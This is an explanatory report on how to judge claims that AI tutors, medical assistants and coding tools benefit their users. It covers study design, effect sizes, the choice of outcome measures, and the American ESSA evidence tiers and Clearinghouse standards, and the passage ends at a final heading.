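# What evidence should be required for claims that an AI system benefits its users

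## What a benefit claim says and how it can be tested

A benefit claim is a statement that using an AI system makes its users better off on some outcome than they would otherwise have been. Companies make such claims about AI tutors, medical chatbots and office assistants, and researchers and journalists repeat them. A typical claim is that an AI tutor, a program that talks students through problems in ordinary language, raises mathematics scores. School districts, hospitals and employers rely on these claims when they choose a system for people to use. Such organisations are deployers. The students, patients or staff who use the system often had no part in the choice.

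Most of the difficulty comes from the words "than they would otherwise have been". A student who spent the year with the tutor did not also spend it without the tutor, so nobody can observe both scores. Drug regulators face the same problem. ECA Academy's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted* quotes their guideline on trial statistics, which defines a treatment effect by comparing what would happen to the same patients under each treatment. One of those outcomes is always unobserved, and study designs differ in how well they estimate it.

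### The five parts of a claim

The claim "this AI tutor raises mathematics scores" is testable only once someone has specified the system and its version, the users, the outcome, the comparison condition and the time span. Medical researchers specify nearly the same things before they begin a study. BMJ Best Practice's *Writing a protocol* lists them as PICOT: population, intervention, comparison, outcome, time frame.

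A claim should state the system's version because a company can change the language model, the hidden instructions that make it coach or simply answer, or the screen through which students reach it, and still keep the product's name. For this reason, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020), which sets out the CONSORT-AI checklist for medical trials of AI, tells researchers to state which version they used. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found complete version information in only 17 of 74 reports of medical trials. The information counted as complete only if the report also stated, for example, whether the version changed during the trial, and many reports gave partial information. Even so, a hospital reading most of these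 reports could not be sure that it was buying the system the researchers had tested.

"Students" is just as loose. It could mean everyone in the seventh grade, those in remedial sessions, or those who signed up. The person using the system may not be the one who is supposed to benefit. Tutor CoPilot gives suggestions to human tutors, and the researchers who tested it measured what the tutors' students learned, using "exit tickets", short checks at the end of a lesson. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* notes that the study was not designed to measure direct effects on the state's end-of-year test. A seller could call a gain on either measure "higher mathematics scores", but a superintendent probably has the state test in mind.

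The comparison condition is what the people without the system did instead. McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024), in *Defining the criteria for including studies*, a chapter of the standard handbook for reviewers of medical evidence, write that it needs "particular clarity", since it might be nothing, the usual care or a rival treatment. Two trials in one Tennessee school district used different comparisons. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, compared Khan Academy's practice platform and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with the usual remedial teaching, which already included other mathematics software. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) compared a practice program with and without AI support. A district that is thinking of replacing its remedial sessions needs the first kind of comparison, while one that already owns the practice software and is deciding whether to pay for the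 AI component needs the second.

The time span covers how long people had the system and when the result was measured. It matters because effects tend to fade. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, advises readers to expect larger effects from tests given right after a programme than from tests given months or years later.

With all five parts filled in, the claim is longer, but a study can show it to be false. The full claim is that seventh-graders in this district who have version 3 of the tutor from September to May, instead of their current practice software, will score higher on the state mathematics test in May than they would have with that software.

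### One invented tutor, measured several ways

Suppose a company supplies this tutor to a district where any seventh-grader may use it and half of them do. Scores on the state test have a standard deviation (SD) of 40 points. The SD measures how widely scores spread around the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of students score within 40 points of the average. In May, users average 530 and non-users 510, and the company announces a gain of 20 points.

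In September, before anyone had logged on, the future users averaged 506 and the future non-users 498, so 8 of the announced 20 points were there at the start. Students who volunteer for extra mathematics tend to be better at it already, and they may have keener parents or a quieter place to work.

The company could instead point out that its users' scores rose by 24 points between September and May. But non-users' scores rose by 12 points over the same months, because schools teach mathematics with or without the tutor. The What Works Clearinghouse (2022), the US Department of Education's service for reviewing education research, does not review studies that compare only a single group before and after a programme. In such a study, no analysis can separate the product's effect from changes that would have happened over time anyway.

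A better method is a quasi-experiment, which compares users with similar non-users but does not assign them at random. An analyst might match each user to a non-user with the same September score, which in this example leaves a difference of about 12 points. But matched students can still differ in ways the September test did not measure. Suppose two students both scored 500, but one opens the tutor every evening and the other never does. They probably also differ in something else, such as determination, that would have raised the first student's score even without the tutor. The What Works Clearinghouse requires quasi-experiments to address differences between the groups at the start. It still places less confidence in their results than in those of a well-run randomised trial, and the evidence tiers that American schools use to grade studies rank the two designs similarly.

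A randomised trial offers the system to people chosen at random. Suppose the district has 4,000 seventh-graders and draws lots to offer the tutor to 2,000 of them. The two halves will have roughly equal numbers of determined students, students with private tutors, and students with any other trait, including traits nobody thought to measure. A difference between the halves in May then comes from either the offer or chance, and statisticians can estimate how large a difference chance alone is likely to produce. The halves can still become different after the draw if, for example, weaker students in one half move away or miss the test.

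Suppose the half with the offer averages 4 points more in May. Researchers usually convert such a difference into an effect size, so that they can compare results from tests with different scales:

effect size = (average with the offer − average without it) ÷ SD = 4 ÷ 40 = 0.10 SD

An effect of 0.10 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Von Hippel, in *Multiply by 37 (or Divide by 0.023)*, approximates this gain in percentile points by multiplying the effect in SDs by 37, which here gives 3.7. The same effect moves a student at the 10th percentile only to about the 12th, so Kraft recommends stating both the starting and ending percentiles.

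These conversions leave a lot of room to make a result look better. Class averages vary much less than individual students' scores, so dividing by the SD of class averages gives a larger number from the same data. Kraft estimates that choices of this kind make effects look roughly 1.5 to 3 times as large. If class averages in the example have an SD of 17 points, the 4 points become 0.24 SD. The company could also divide by the 12 points that students gain in an ordinary year and advertise a third of a year of extra learning. In a grade where students normally gain 40 points, the same effect would be a tenth of a year. A 2019 commentary in Education Week described major flaws in "years of learning" as a measure and recommended other translations, such as percentile changes. Even the term "effect size" can mislead. The company's original 20 points come to 0.50 SD, which plenty of published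 work would call an effect size, although much of it was not caused by the tutor.

The 4 points are an estimate, and another lottery would have produced a somewhat different figure. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the district could rerun the lottery many times and calculate an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. With 2,000 students in each group, the interval here runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points. Because it excludes zero, researchers would call the result statistically significant, meaning that if the tutor had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than 5 per cent of the time. What Works Clearinghouse's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) describes significance as a likelihood below 5 per cent that the difference is due to chance, which is common shorthand but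 not quite right. The interval is more useful than the significance label because an effect of 1.5 points and one of 6.5 might lead a district to different decisions.

Districts seldom randomise individual students, because a teacher cannot easily run two different lessons in one room and children look at each other's screens. Researchers mostly randomise whole classes, grades or schools instead, which is called cluster randomisation (Oreopoulos and Low assigned grades within schools). This makes the results less precise. Students in one class share a teacher and their scores rise and fall together, so 25 classmates provide less information than 25 students picked separately.

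If the 4,000 students sit in 160 classes of 25, and 15 per cent of the variation in scores lies between classes, the standard correction factor is 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15 = 4.6. The trial is then about as informative as one that assigned 870 students individually. The interval around the same 4 points now runs from about −1.3 to 9.3, so the district can no longer rule out that the tutor has no effect. Adjusting for September scores would recover much of the lost precision. But if one side of the trial has only a single class or school, no adjustment can separate the tutor's effect from that of the teacher or school.

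Take-up is the share of people offered a system who use it. In the example, the 4 points are an average over all 2,000 students offered the tutor, although only half of them ever open it. This average is the effect of the offer, which statisticians call "intention to treat". Dividing it by the take-up gives 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 points, the effect on those who used the tutor. The division is valid only if the offer made no difference to students who ignored it and nobody without the offer used the tutor. Comparing only the students who logged on with everyone in the other half is not valid, because it reintroduces the volunteers' head start.

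If the users in the trial resemble the company's earlier users, then 8 of the company's 20 points came from the head start, 4 from other ways the volunteers differed, and 8 from the tutor. A parent whose child will certainly use the tutor can reasonably rely on the tutor's 8 points. The district is paying for everyone and cannot make students open the program, so it should base its decision on the average gain across all students, which is 4 points.

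### Benefit studies and safety evaluations

A safety evaluation tests whether a system does or enables harm, and developers usually run it on the model before release. For the tutor, evaluators might send the model several thousand messages like those a twelve-year-old could write, some of them about self-harm, and count the bad replies. No student has to take part, and the evaluators may catch a rare failure that would never come up in a trial with a few thousand students. But the tutor could give no bad replies and still not help anyone learn mathematics. Testing whether students learn requires measuring them against a comparison group over the time span in the claim.

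The two kinds of study overlap because some harms can be detected only with a comparison group. A tutor could give polite, correct replies every time and still leave students less able to work alone, and an evaluator reading the conversations one at a time might see nothing wrong. McKenzie and colleagues tell reviewers of medical evidence to cover adverse outcomes as well as beneficial ones, and the same rule makes sense for a trial of a tutor.

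A developer can finish a safety evaluation before release, but a study of a year's use requires a working product and takes at least a year. Khan Academy launched Khanmigo in 2023, and the paper on its two-year trial is dated August 2026. Meanwhile, more products enter the market. Bellwether's *Measuring Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2025) cites a database of more than 300 AI tools for education and reports that most are measured by things like logins or hours saved. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a brief from the National Student Support Accelerator, a tutoring research group at Stanford, rates tutoring by AI alone as of "unknown effectiveness" and says that published research lags behind what schools are already doing.

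Trials in medicine are increasing quickly from a low base. Ko and colleagues cite a review from late 2024 that identified only five published trials of language models in health care. Their own search, which ran to April 2026 and covered generative AI for any medical purpose, found 73. The median report had 100 participants. With 50 people in each group and no adjustment for earlier scores, a confidence interval extends about 0.4 SD on either side of the estimate, which is four times the effect of the invented tutor.

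So a deployer will often be considering a system that has been tested for safety and has many customers, but nobody has measured its effect on users. The deployer can buy the system anyway, wait for someone else to run a trial, or run its own. The practical question is how much evidence of benefit the deployer should require before buying, and who should have to produce it.

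## Deciding which outcome counts as a benefit

A deployer cannot say how much evidence it wants until it has decided what the evidence should be about. Of the five parts of a claim, the outcome is the easiest for a seller to swap for something cheaper to measure. The company that sells the invented mathematics tutor could put any of these in a brochure:

| Outcome | What the company might report |
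|---|---|
| Usage | Students opened the tutor 400,000 times this year |
| Satisfaction | Most students like it |
| Self-reported gain | Most students think they learned more with it |
| Benchmark score | The model inside the tutor solves 97 per cent of seventh-grade problems |
| Performance with the tool | Students get more practice problems right while they use it |
| Unassisted outcome | Students score higher on a test they take without it |
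| Lasting real-world result | Students do better in mathematics two years later |

An unassisted outcome is a result measured when the user no longer has the AI system. The list runs roughly from the weakest to the strongest evidence that students are learning mathematics. The order changes for other purposes. An office that buys an assistant to get its reports written may care only about the reports, in which case measuring performance with the tool is enough.

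### Usage, satisfaction and people's own estimates

High usage does not establish that an AI system benefits its users, because some people use it to avoid doing the work. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 secondary students in one Chinese county, where reported use of generative AI rose from nearly zero in 2022 to about 80 per cent in June 2025. About four in five of the AI users finished their homework much faster than the quickest non-users, scored about as well on it as AI tools do on similar problems, and then did poorly in closed-book exams. The economists infer that these students had AI do the homework. A count of logins would not distinguish them from students who used AI to study.

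Satisfaction has a similar weakness, because people tend to like whatever saves them effort. Iris, an AI tutor built at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), gives programming students hints but withholds full solutions. TUM's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which students worked on one task with Iris, with ChatGPT, or with ordinary web resources and no AI. The group's own page, Iris' *Study Results*, reports that students found ChatGPT easier to use than Iris and rated it higher for getting them out of difficulties (4.08 against 3.49), but learned no more with it. The researchers call this a "comfort trap". A 2026 Stanford review of 52 studies by Walker, Fesler and colleagues also found that how much people like a tool often doesn't match how much they learn from it.

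A seemingly more direct measure is to ask people whether they learned anything, as the Munich group did in 2024 on three courses that used Iris. Half of the respondents agreed that Iris had improved their understanding of programming concepts. Of the 1,655 students on the courses, 221 had sent Iris at least ten messages and 121 filled in the survey, so the half that agreed was about 60 people who had kept using the tool and chose to reply. More basically, even if every student had replied, they could only have guessed what they would have learned otherwise.

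People can overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked students who had studied a topic without AI how much it would have raised their test scores. The average guess was 25.5 percentage points, but the actual effect a week after the study session was 3.9. Students who had been free to use AI guessed 3.0 points, which is close, but they rated their knowledge of the topic no higher than the other group did, although they scored better. In a Turkish trial reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), students with plain GPT-4 did worse on an exam than students without it and did not notice that they had learned less.

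Contractor and Reyes point out that professionals misjudge AI's effects too, citing a trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In early 2025 METR had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. The developers predicted that AI would make them 24 per cent faster. Afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with it.

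That slowdown is out of date as an estimate of what AI does for developers. METR began a second round in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers, and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR suspected that these figures understated the speedup, because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and those are probably the tasks on which it helps most. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but could not determine by how much. The first trial is still a good warning about self-reports, since the developers misjudged AI's effect on their working time by almost 40 percentage points, even though they had just done the work themselves in familiar code.

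### From benchmark scores to people

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has some of the most striking scores on medical benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to score AI systems. It imitates a panel of doctors with different approaches, and works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests until it settles on a diagnosis. In 2025, Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* reported that the system correctly diagnosed 85 per cent of 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with about 20 per cent for a panel of 21 doctors. But The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the doctors worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues.

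Microsoft's next study appeared in Science in October 2026 and addressed two of the obvious complaints. The company's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reports that generalist doctors could now use reference materials, and that the researchers added more typical emergency cases to the rare and difficult ones. MAI-DxO was right on 83 per cent of the difficult cases, compared with 36 per cent for the doctors, and on 80 per cent of the emergency cases, compared with 47 per cent.

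Those numbers are strong evidence that the system is good at diagnosing simulated cases, but they don't measure whether patients would be better off. In a simulated case, the system can get the relevant facts from a file by asking the right questions, whereas a frightened person may forget a symptom, describe it badly or ignore the advice. Microsoft acknowledged in 2025 that it had not evaluated the system in real clinical settings, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft's Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics*. The 2026 cases were also simulations.

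*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led trial that measured how much of a model's knowledge can fail to reach its user. The trial asked 1,298 people in the UK to read medical scenarios, identify the underlying condition and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or waiting at home. It randomly assigned them to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) or any source they liked.

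When Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People who used the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They did no better on either measure than people who used a source of their own choosing. Some participants left out important details, and some did not act on a correct suggestion from the model.

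The Oxford result does not contradict Microsoft's. The three models are now old, the participants were acting out an illness, and a system like MAI-DxO, which asks for missing details, might lose much less accuracy in conversation. But Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients and found that the simulations did not predict how real people would fail. A hospital that wants its doctors to use MAI-DxO would therefore need a study of doctors with and without it. A health service that wants to offer something similar to the public would need a separate study in which members of the public type the questions.

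### Results while people have the tool

Measuring people while they use the system catches the kind of failure that appeared in the Oxford trial, but it doesn't settle which outcome to count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in a 2026 study that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent (summarised in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Downloads did not rise to match. One likely reason is that people still have to review and test the code and decide what is worth building, and extra code does not speed up those jobs. A vendor that counted code could advertise six times the gain of one that counted releases, though an employer would probably care more about releases.

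When the purpose is learning, students' results while using an AI tool can suggest the opposite of its effect on what they learn. Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly a thousand mathematics students at a high school in Turkey, covering about 15 per cent of the curriculum in each of three grades. In each session, students first worked on practice problems with their notes and textbook. One group also had GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT. A second had GPT Tutor, which had hidden instructions to give hints, drawing on teachers' input. A third had no AI. All the students then took an exam without notes, textbooks or AI.

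On the practice problems, students with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than the group without AI, and those with GPT Tutor 127 per cent higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the group without AI, or about 0.19 SD, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same (−0.01 SD). A school that looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that both products worked, when one had done harm and the other had made no measurable difference. Bastani and colleagues found in the logs that students often asked GPT Base for the solution and copied it, while with GPT Tutor they more often asked for help or tried an answer themselves, which may explain the exam results.

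The Munich programming trial found the same gap between practice and learning, but no harm. Students with ChatGPT averaged 72 per cent on the exercise, students with Iris 58 per cent and students without AI 30 per cent. All three groups improved by similar amounts on a knowledge test. These results deserve some caution because the researchers kept only 275 of the 452 students after quality checks, which may have left the groups less alike. With about 90 students in each group, a confidence interval on the learning result extends roughly 0.3 SD either way, so the trial could have missed a gain large enough to matter to a school.

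### Results after the tool is gone

Employers face a version of the same problem when their staff have to learn something new. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python code library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution if they asked. All of them then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored about 4 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 SD, and was not significantly faster. (Both researchers did the work through Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, so the result did not flatter their sponsor.)

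With so few people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The instructions matter too. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told participants to finish as fast as they could, which resembles working to a deadline but not taking a training course. Even under the same instructions, people with the assistant used it in very different ways. Four had it write the code, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors. They took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Two generated the code first and then questioned the assistant about it. They scored 86 per cent, but two people are too few to base a training policy on.

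*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT (2026)* describes an experiment in which AI saved students time. On one task, students with ChatGPT took about 6 minutes and students without it took about 11. But the ChatGPT group remembered 0.71 SD less immediately afterwards and was still behind 48 hours later. The gap did not widen, which suggests that these students had taken in less to begin with, rather than forgotten faster.

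Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI improved learning, contrary to what these trials alone might suggest. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a short essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and about 70 per cent of those did. The group allowed AI scored 0.28 SD higher than the other group on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and 0.21 SD higher when tested without AI a week later.

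Both numbers are less certain than they look. On the first test, students in the AI group broke the rules more often by looking things up. When the researchers excluded everyone who admitted to this, the effect fell to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, but its result is not quite significant at the 5 per cent level. Still, the AI group also wrote better unaided essays a week later, by 0.24 SD, with similar uncertainty.

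Their essays also show how performance with the tool can mislead. Some students used ChatGPT as a tutor, mostly to explain concepts, and others had it write for them. In the first session, graders rated the essays of students who had it write for them 1.50 SD above those of the group without AI. A week later, when these students had to write for themselves, they scored 0.14 SD below that group. Students who used it as a tutor scored only 0.09 SD above the group without AI on the first essay, but 0.34 SD above it on the first test and 0.24 SD above it on the second.

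The comparison between the two kinds of student is suggestive at best, because only 9 per cent of the AI users (six or seven people) had it do the work throughout, and they chose to work that way. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers steered randomly chosen learners towards using the same tool for support. Contractor and Reyes found six of these, and in four of them the steering raised later test scores. One of the four compared GPT Tutor with GPT Base and found a difference of 0.18 SD on the exam. The Munich comparison between Iris and ChatGPT is one of the two exceptions. So the way people use a tool seems to affect what they learn, but a product that only gives hints will not reliably lead them to use it in a way that helps.

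Time probably explains some of the disagreement as well. At Middlebury everyone had the same 35 minutes and knew that a test was coming, so students who saved time on writing spent it on reading and searching. The researchers designed the study this way to measure how much students learn from a given amount of study. In the Chinese county, AI users cut the average time on a homework assignment from 64 minutes to 45, and they did not have to spend the other 19 on mathematics. AI could increase how much students learn per minute but reduce how much they learn in a year. Contractor and Reyes say their findings do not imply that widespread AI use would raise learning overall.

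In a collection of 14 other studies, the average effect of AI on learning was 0.19 SD (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). That average covers very different tools and comparisons, so a deployer should not expect its own product to match it. Results with the tool are a poor guide to results without it. Results with the tool overstated the benefit in Munich and hid a loss in Turkey, and at Middlebury the students with the least impressive essays were among those who learned most.

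Testing people without AI is an improvement on a satisfaction survey, but the results can still be unreliable. Participants may use AI anyway. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it, and the researchers had to change recruitment platforms and watch screen recordings to stop this. An unassisted test also doesn't correct for weak design elsewhere in the study, such as a bad comparison. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning (2026)*, which covers programming and treats the two outcomes separately, rates several of the learning studies it includes as having a high risk of bias.

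### Results that last

Most of the unassisted tests above came within an hour or a week. Strömberg and colleagues could follow students for up to 30 months, because they had school records and the dates on which students said they had started using AI. They compared how the scores of adopters and non-adopters changed. Within six months of starting, adopters' homework scores had risen by 18 per cent and their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20 per cent. Their scores fell by 24 per cent on high school entrance exams and by 18 per cent on college entrance exams. The full loss on the entrance exams took about two years to appear, so a one-year trial that used them would have understated it.

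The losses are enormous by the standards of education research, at 1.3 to 1.5 SD on the entrance exams. The economists explain that averaging across subjects shrinks the SD and so inflates the figure, and that on a more usual scale the effects are about half as large, which is still startling. The study is a quasi-experiment that assumes adopters' scores would have moved in parallel with everyone else's without AI. A student who is losing interest in school might start outsourcing homework to AI and begin to fail exams in the same term, and the method would attribute the lower scores to AI. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam results, which fits the explanation that outsourcing homework caused the losses, but would also fit a loss of interest in school.

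Deployers also have to wait a long time for evidence of lasting results. The same study found that the loss after five months of AI use shrank from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to about 16 per cent by June 2025, perhaps because students or teachers were adapting. By the time anyone can measure a two-year effect, the product and the way people use it have both changed. A district might reasonably buy based on an end-of-year test taken without AI, then keep checking later results for signs that the purchase was a mistake.

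### When people will always have the tool

Some people reject unassisted tests altogether. Nobody judges an accountant by how well she works without a spreadsheet, and someone who will have AI throughout her career has little reason to care how she would do without it. They could also cite *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before (2026)*, which asked 331 developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they could not do before. About 37 per cent described such work. An unassisted test would count that benefit as zero, because these people could not do the work without AI. The answers are self-reports from employees of a company that sells AI tools, but the argument would hold even if the true share were much smaller.

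The objection is right when the aim is finished work. If a charity uses AI to translate its leaflets, the benefit depends on the leaflets' accuracy and cost, and there is no reason to test the staff's French. The measure has to include quality and the time other people spend checking and correcting the work.

When the purpose is learning, the outcome that counts is what students can do afterwards, and only a test of the students can show that. Correct homework answers are not a benefit in themselves, because the teacher already has them. It may be sensible for schools to stop teaching some skills that AI does well, but while fractions are on the curriculum, a company that claims to teach fractions should have to show that students can do them.

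The hardest cases are those in which people keep the tool but must check its work. Bastani and colleagues argue that learning matters for long-term productivity partly because AI makes mistakes that users must catch. In the study by Shen and Tamkin, the largest gap between the two groups was on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code). The group without AI had run into more errors during the task, and the researchers think that solving them taught those people to debug. A programmer who learned the library with AI might therefore be less able to notice when AI gets it wrong, and permanent access to AI would not solve that problem.

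How much it matters that users lose the ability to check an AI's work depends on how often the AI is wrong and whether anything else will catch its errors. Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4, and current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. If a system became so reliable at a task that human checking added nothing, losing the ability to check would do no harm. AI does not seem to be that reliable yet at most professional work. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, from October 2026, still describes AI as supplying skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, and leaves developers to supply the missing judgment.

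An employer can test for this directly by giving staff the AI system and a set of its answers, some of them wrong, then counting how many errors they catch and how many correct answers they change to wrong ones. Ordinary productivity studies and exams without AI don't measure that. The employer may need to look at experienced and junior staff separately, because the same tool can affect them differently. In a 2026 study of patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues, which Contractor and Reyes cite, practice with an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones.

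A hospital that buys a diagnostic assistant may need to measure two outcomes. The first is how often doctors reach the right diagnosis with the assistant, which matters to this year's patients. The second is how well trainees diagnose without it, because in ten years they will be the senior doctors who decide when to overrule it.

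## Grading the study design: education's evidence tiers

A deployer that has chosen an outcome still has to decide how far to trust the study that measured it. American schools have had a legal scale for this since 2015, when Congress passed the Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), the main federal law on school funding. The act sorts evidence into four tiers, and software companies often display their tier as a badge. (Health services have similar scales, such as the framework for digital products from NICE, which advises the health service in England.)

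### What the four tiers require

The top three tiers each require at least one well-designed study that found a statistically significant benefit, according to the law in govinfo's *Definitions*. "Strong" evidence requires an experiment and "moderate" evidence requires a quasi-experiment, but a correlational study with statistical controls is enough for "promising" evidence. Such a study might look at whether students who spend more time on an AI tutor score higher, after adjusting for their earlier scores.

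The Department of Education's regulation, 34 CFR 77.1, adds numbers to this outline. CustomsMobile's *Definitions that apply to all Department programs* carries the version in force in June 2026, which sets these conditions for a single study:

| Tier | Design | Result | Sample and setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong | Experiment that meets the What Works Clearinghouse's standards without reservations | A significant benefit and no overriding significant harm | At least 350 people across more than one site, overlapping with the buyer's population and setting |
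| 2. Moderate | Experiment or quasi-experiment that meets the standards, with or without reservations | Same | At least 350 people across more than one site, overlapping with the buyer's population or setting |
| 3. Promising | Either of the above, or a correlational study with controls for selection | Same | No minimum |
| 4. Demonstrates a rationale | No study of the product needed | None needed | No minimum |

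The experiment is usually a randomised trial. A site can be a single school, so two schools are enough. Several studies of the same product can pool their students to reach 350. A company can qualify with a Clearinghouse report on its product instead of a single study. A "positive effect" in such a report counts as moderate evidence with as few as 20 students, as long as they come from more than one site.

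The lowest tier requires a logic model, which explains how the product should lead to the outcome, and citations of good research suggesting that it will. The statute also requires ongoing efforts to study the effects. The U.S. Department of Education's *Tier 4* gives the example of a district that likes a new science app but finds no rigorous evidence on it. The district tries the app in four classrooms, where 100 students use it three times a week for eight weeks, and surveys the students before and after. Their "science identity" improves, and the district plans to use the app in more schools and study it more rigorously.

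That is a sensible way to start, and the pilot shows that teachers can run the app. But without a comparison group, the pilot is not evidence that the app works. A company can advertise Tier 4 without having shown that anyone learned from its product.

The tiers matter most for federal money set aside for struggling schools under section 1003 of the underlying education act, which can pay only for interventions in the top three. The California Department of Education tells districts that the other programmes under Titles I to IV can rely on any of the four tiers. Some programmes require less. The North Carolina Department of Public Instruction's *Evidence-Based Practices* lists no minimum for the basic Title I programmes, and requires evidence for some teacher training only where the state decides it is reasonably available. These rules don't cover what a district buys with its own money,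 so a district can often legally buy an AI tutor without evidence that it works.

### How the Clearinghouse judges a study

The upper two tiers depend on the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse. Under version 5.0 of its handbook, from 2022, reviewers assess a study in a fixed order. They first check that the study is eligible, which excludes simple before-and-after comparisons like the science pilot.

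Reviewers next look at the outcome measure. It must be reliable, measure what it is meant to measure, and work the same way in both groups. It also must not be so close to the product's exercises that only the users have practised for it. A quiz drawn from the tutor's question bank would fail. At the same step, reviewers look for confounding factors, meaning anything besides the product that differs completely between the two groups. If all the students with the tutor took the test in 2026 and all the others took it in 2025, a change in the test or the curriculum could explain a difference in their scores.

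Reviewers next check how students were assigned to classes. If a principal moves keen students into the tutor's classes after the random draw, reviewers no longer treat the study as a sound randomised trial.

The third step covers students who leave or join. Reviewers calculate what share of students is missing from the results overall and how much that share differs between the groups. Uneven losses are especially harmful because they make the groups less alike. With 20 per cent missing overall, the Clearinghouse's stricter limit allows a gap of about 5 percentage points between the groups, and its looser limit allows about 10. In a trial that randomises whole schools, reviewers also consider students who joined after the random assignment, since some parents may have moved their children to get the tutor.

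A trial within these limits can meet the standards without reservations. A trial that has lost too many students, like any quasi-experiment, has to pass a fourth step, baseline equivalence. Reviewers compare the groups' starting scores, using only the students in the final results. A gap of up to 0.05 SD is acceptable. Between 0.05 and 0.25 SD, the researchers must adjust for it statistically. Above 0.25 SD, the study fails because the groups are too different for an adjustment to be trustworthy. In the invented district, the future users started 8 points, or 0.20 SD, ahead, so a comparison of users with non-users could meet the standards only with an adjustment, and even then only "with reservations".

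The Clearinghouse has lost most of its capacity to do these reviews. It is part of the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the Department of Education. In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled institute contracts with a stated value of about $900 million, and in March it laid off most of the institute's staff. In June the department told a court that it would restart a contract to run the Clearinghouse's website but had no plans to restart those that produced new reviews.

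The standards are still in force. OpenGrants' *What does evidence-based mean in a grant application?* listed version 5.0 as current in August 2026, and the regulation allows the department to assess a study itself under that version. Stanford researchers who review studies of AI in schools also apply the Clearinghouse's standards. But a district can't count on finding a recent AI product on the Clearinghouse's site, and the tier on a company's web page may be the company's own reading of the rules.

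### Three claims and their tiers

Suppose three companies sell rival mathematics tutors, and each sends the district a study.

The first company has records from 30,000 students in 12 districts. Those who used its tutor for more than half an hour a week gained 0.25 SD more than those who used it less, after adjusting for September scores and family income. This is a correlational study with controls, so it can reach Tier 3. Without the adjustment, the company would have to claim Tier 4 instead. The large sample reduces the role of chance but does not make up for the lack of random assignment.

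The second company matched 900 users with 900 non-users in the same 20 schools. The users began 0.08 SD ahead, the analysis adjusted for this, and they finished 0.15 SD ahead on the state test, a significant difference. This study qualifies for Tier 2. If the users had begun 0.30 SD ahead, it would have failed the baseline test. The American Institutes for Research's *Every Student Succeeds Act Evidence Criteria* (2019) places quasi-experiments that fail this test in Tier 3.

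The third company randomly assigned 40 of 80 schools, with 8,000 students in total, to use the tutor. Students in those schools scored 0.10 SD higher than the others, a statistically significant difference, and about 5 per cent of students were missing from each group. This trial can reach Tier 1 for a district with similar students and schools, but only Tier 2 for a district with similar students in a very different setting. If 12 of the schools with the tutor and only two of the others had quit before the test, the trial could reach only Tier 2, and only if the remaining students in the two groups had similar enough starting scores.

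A superintendent who chose by the size of the advertised gain would pick the first company, which has the weakest evidence.

### What a tier leaves out

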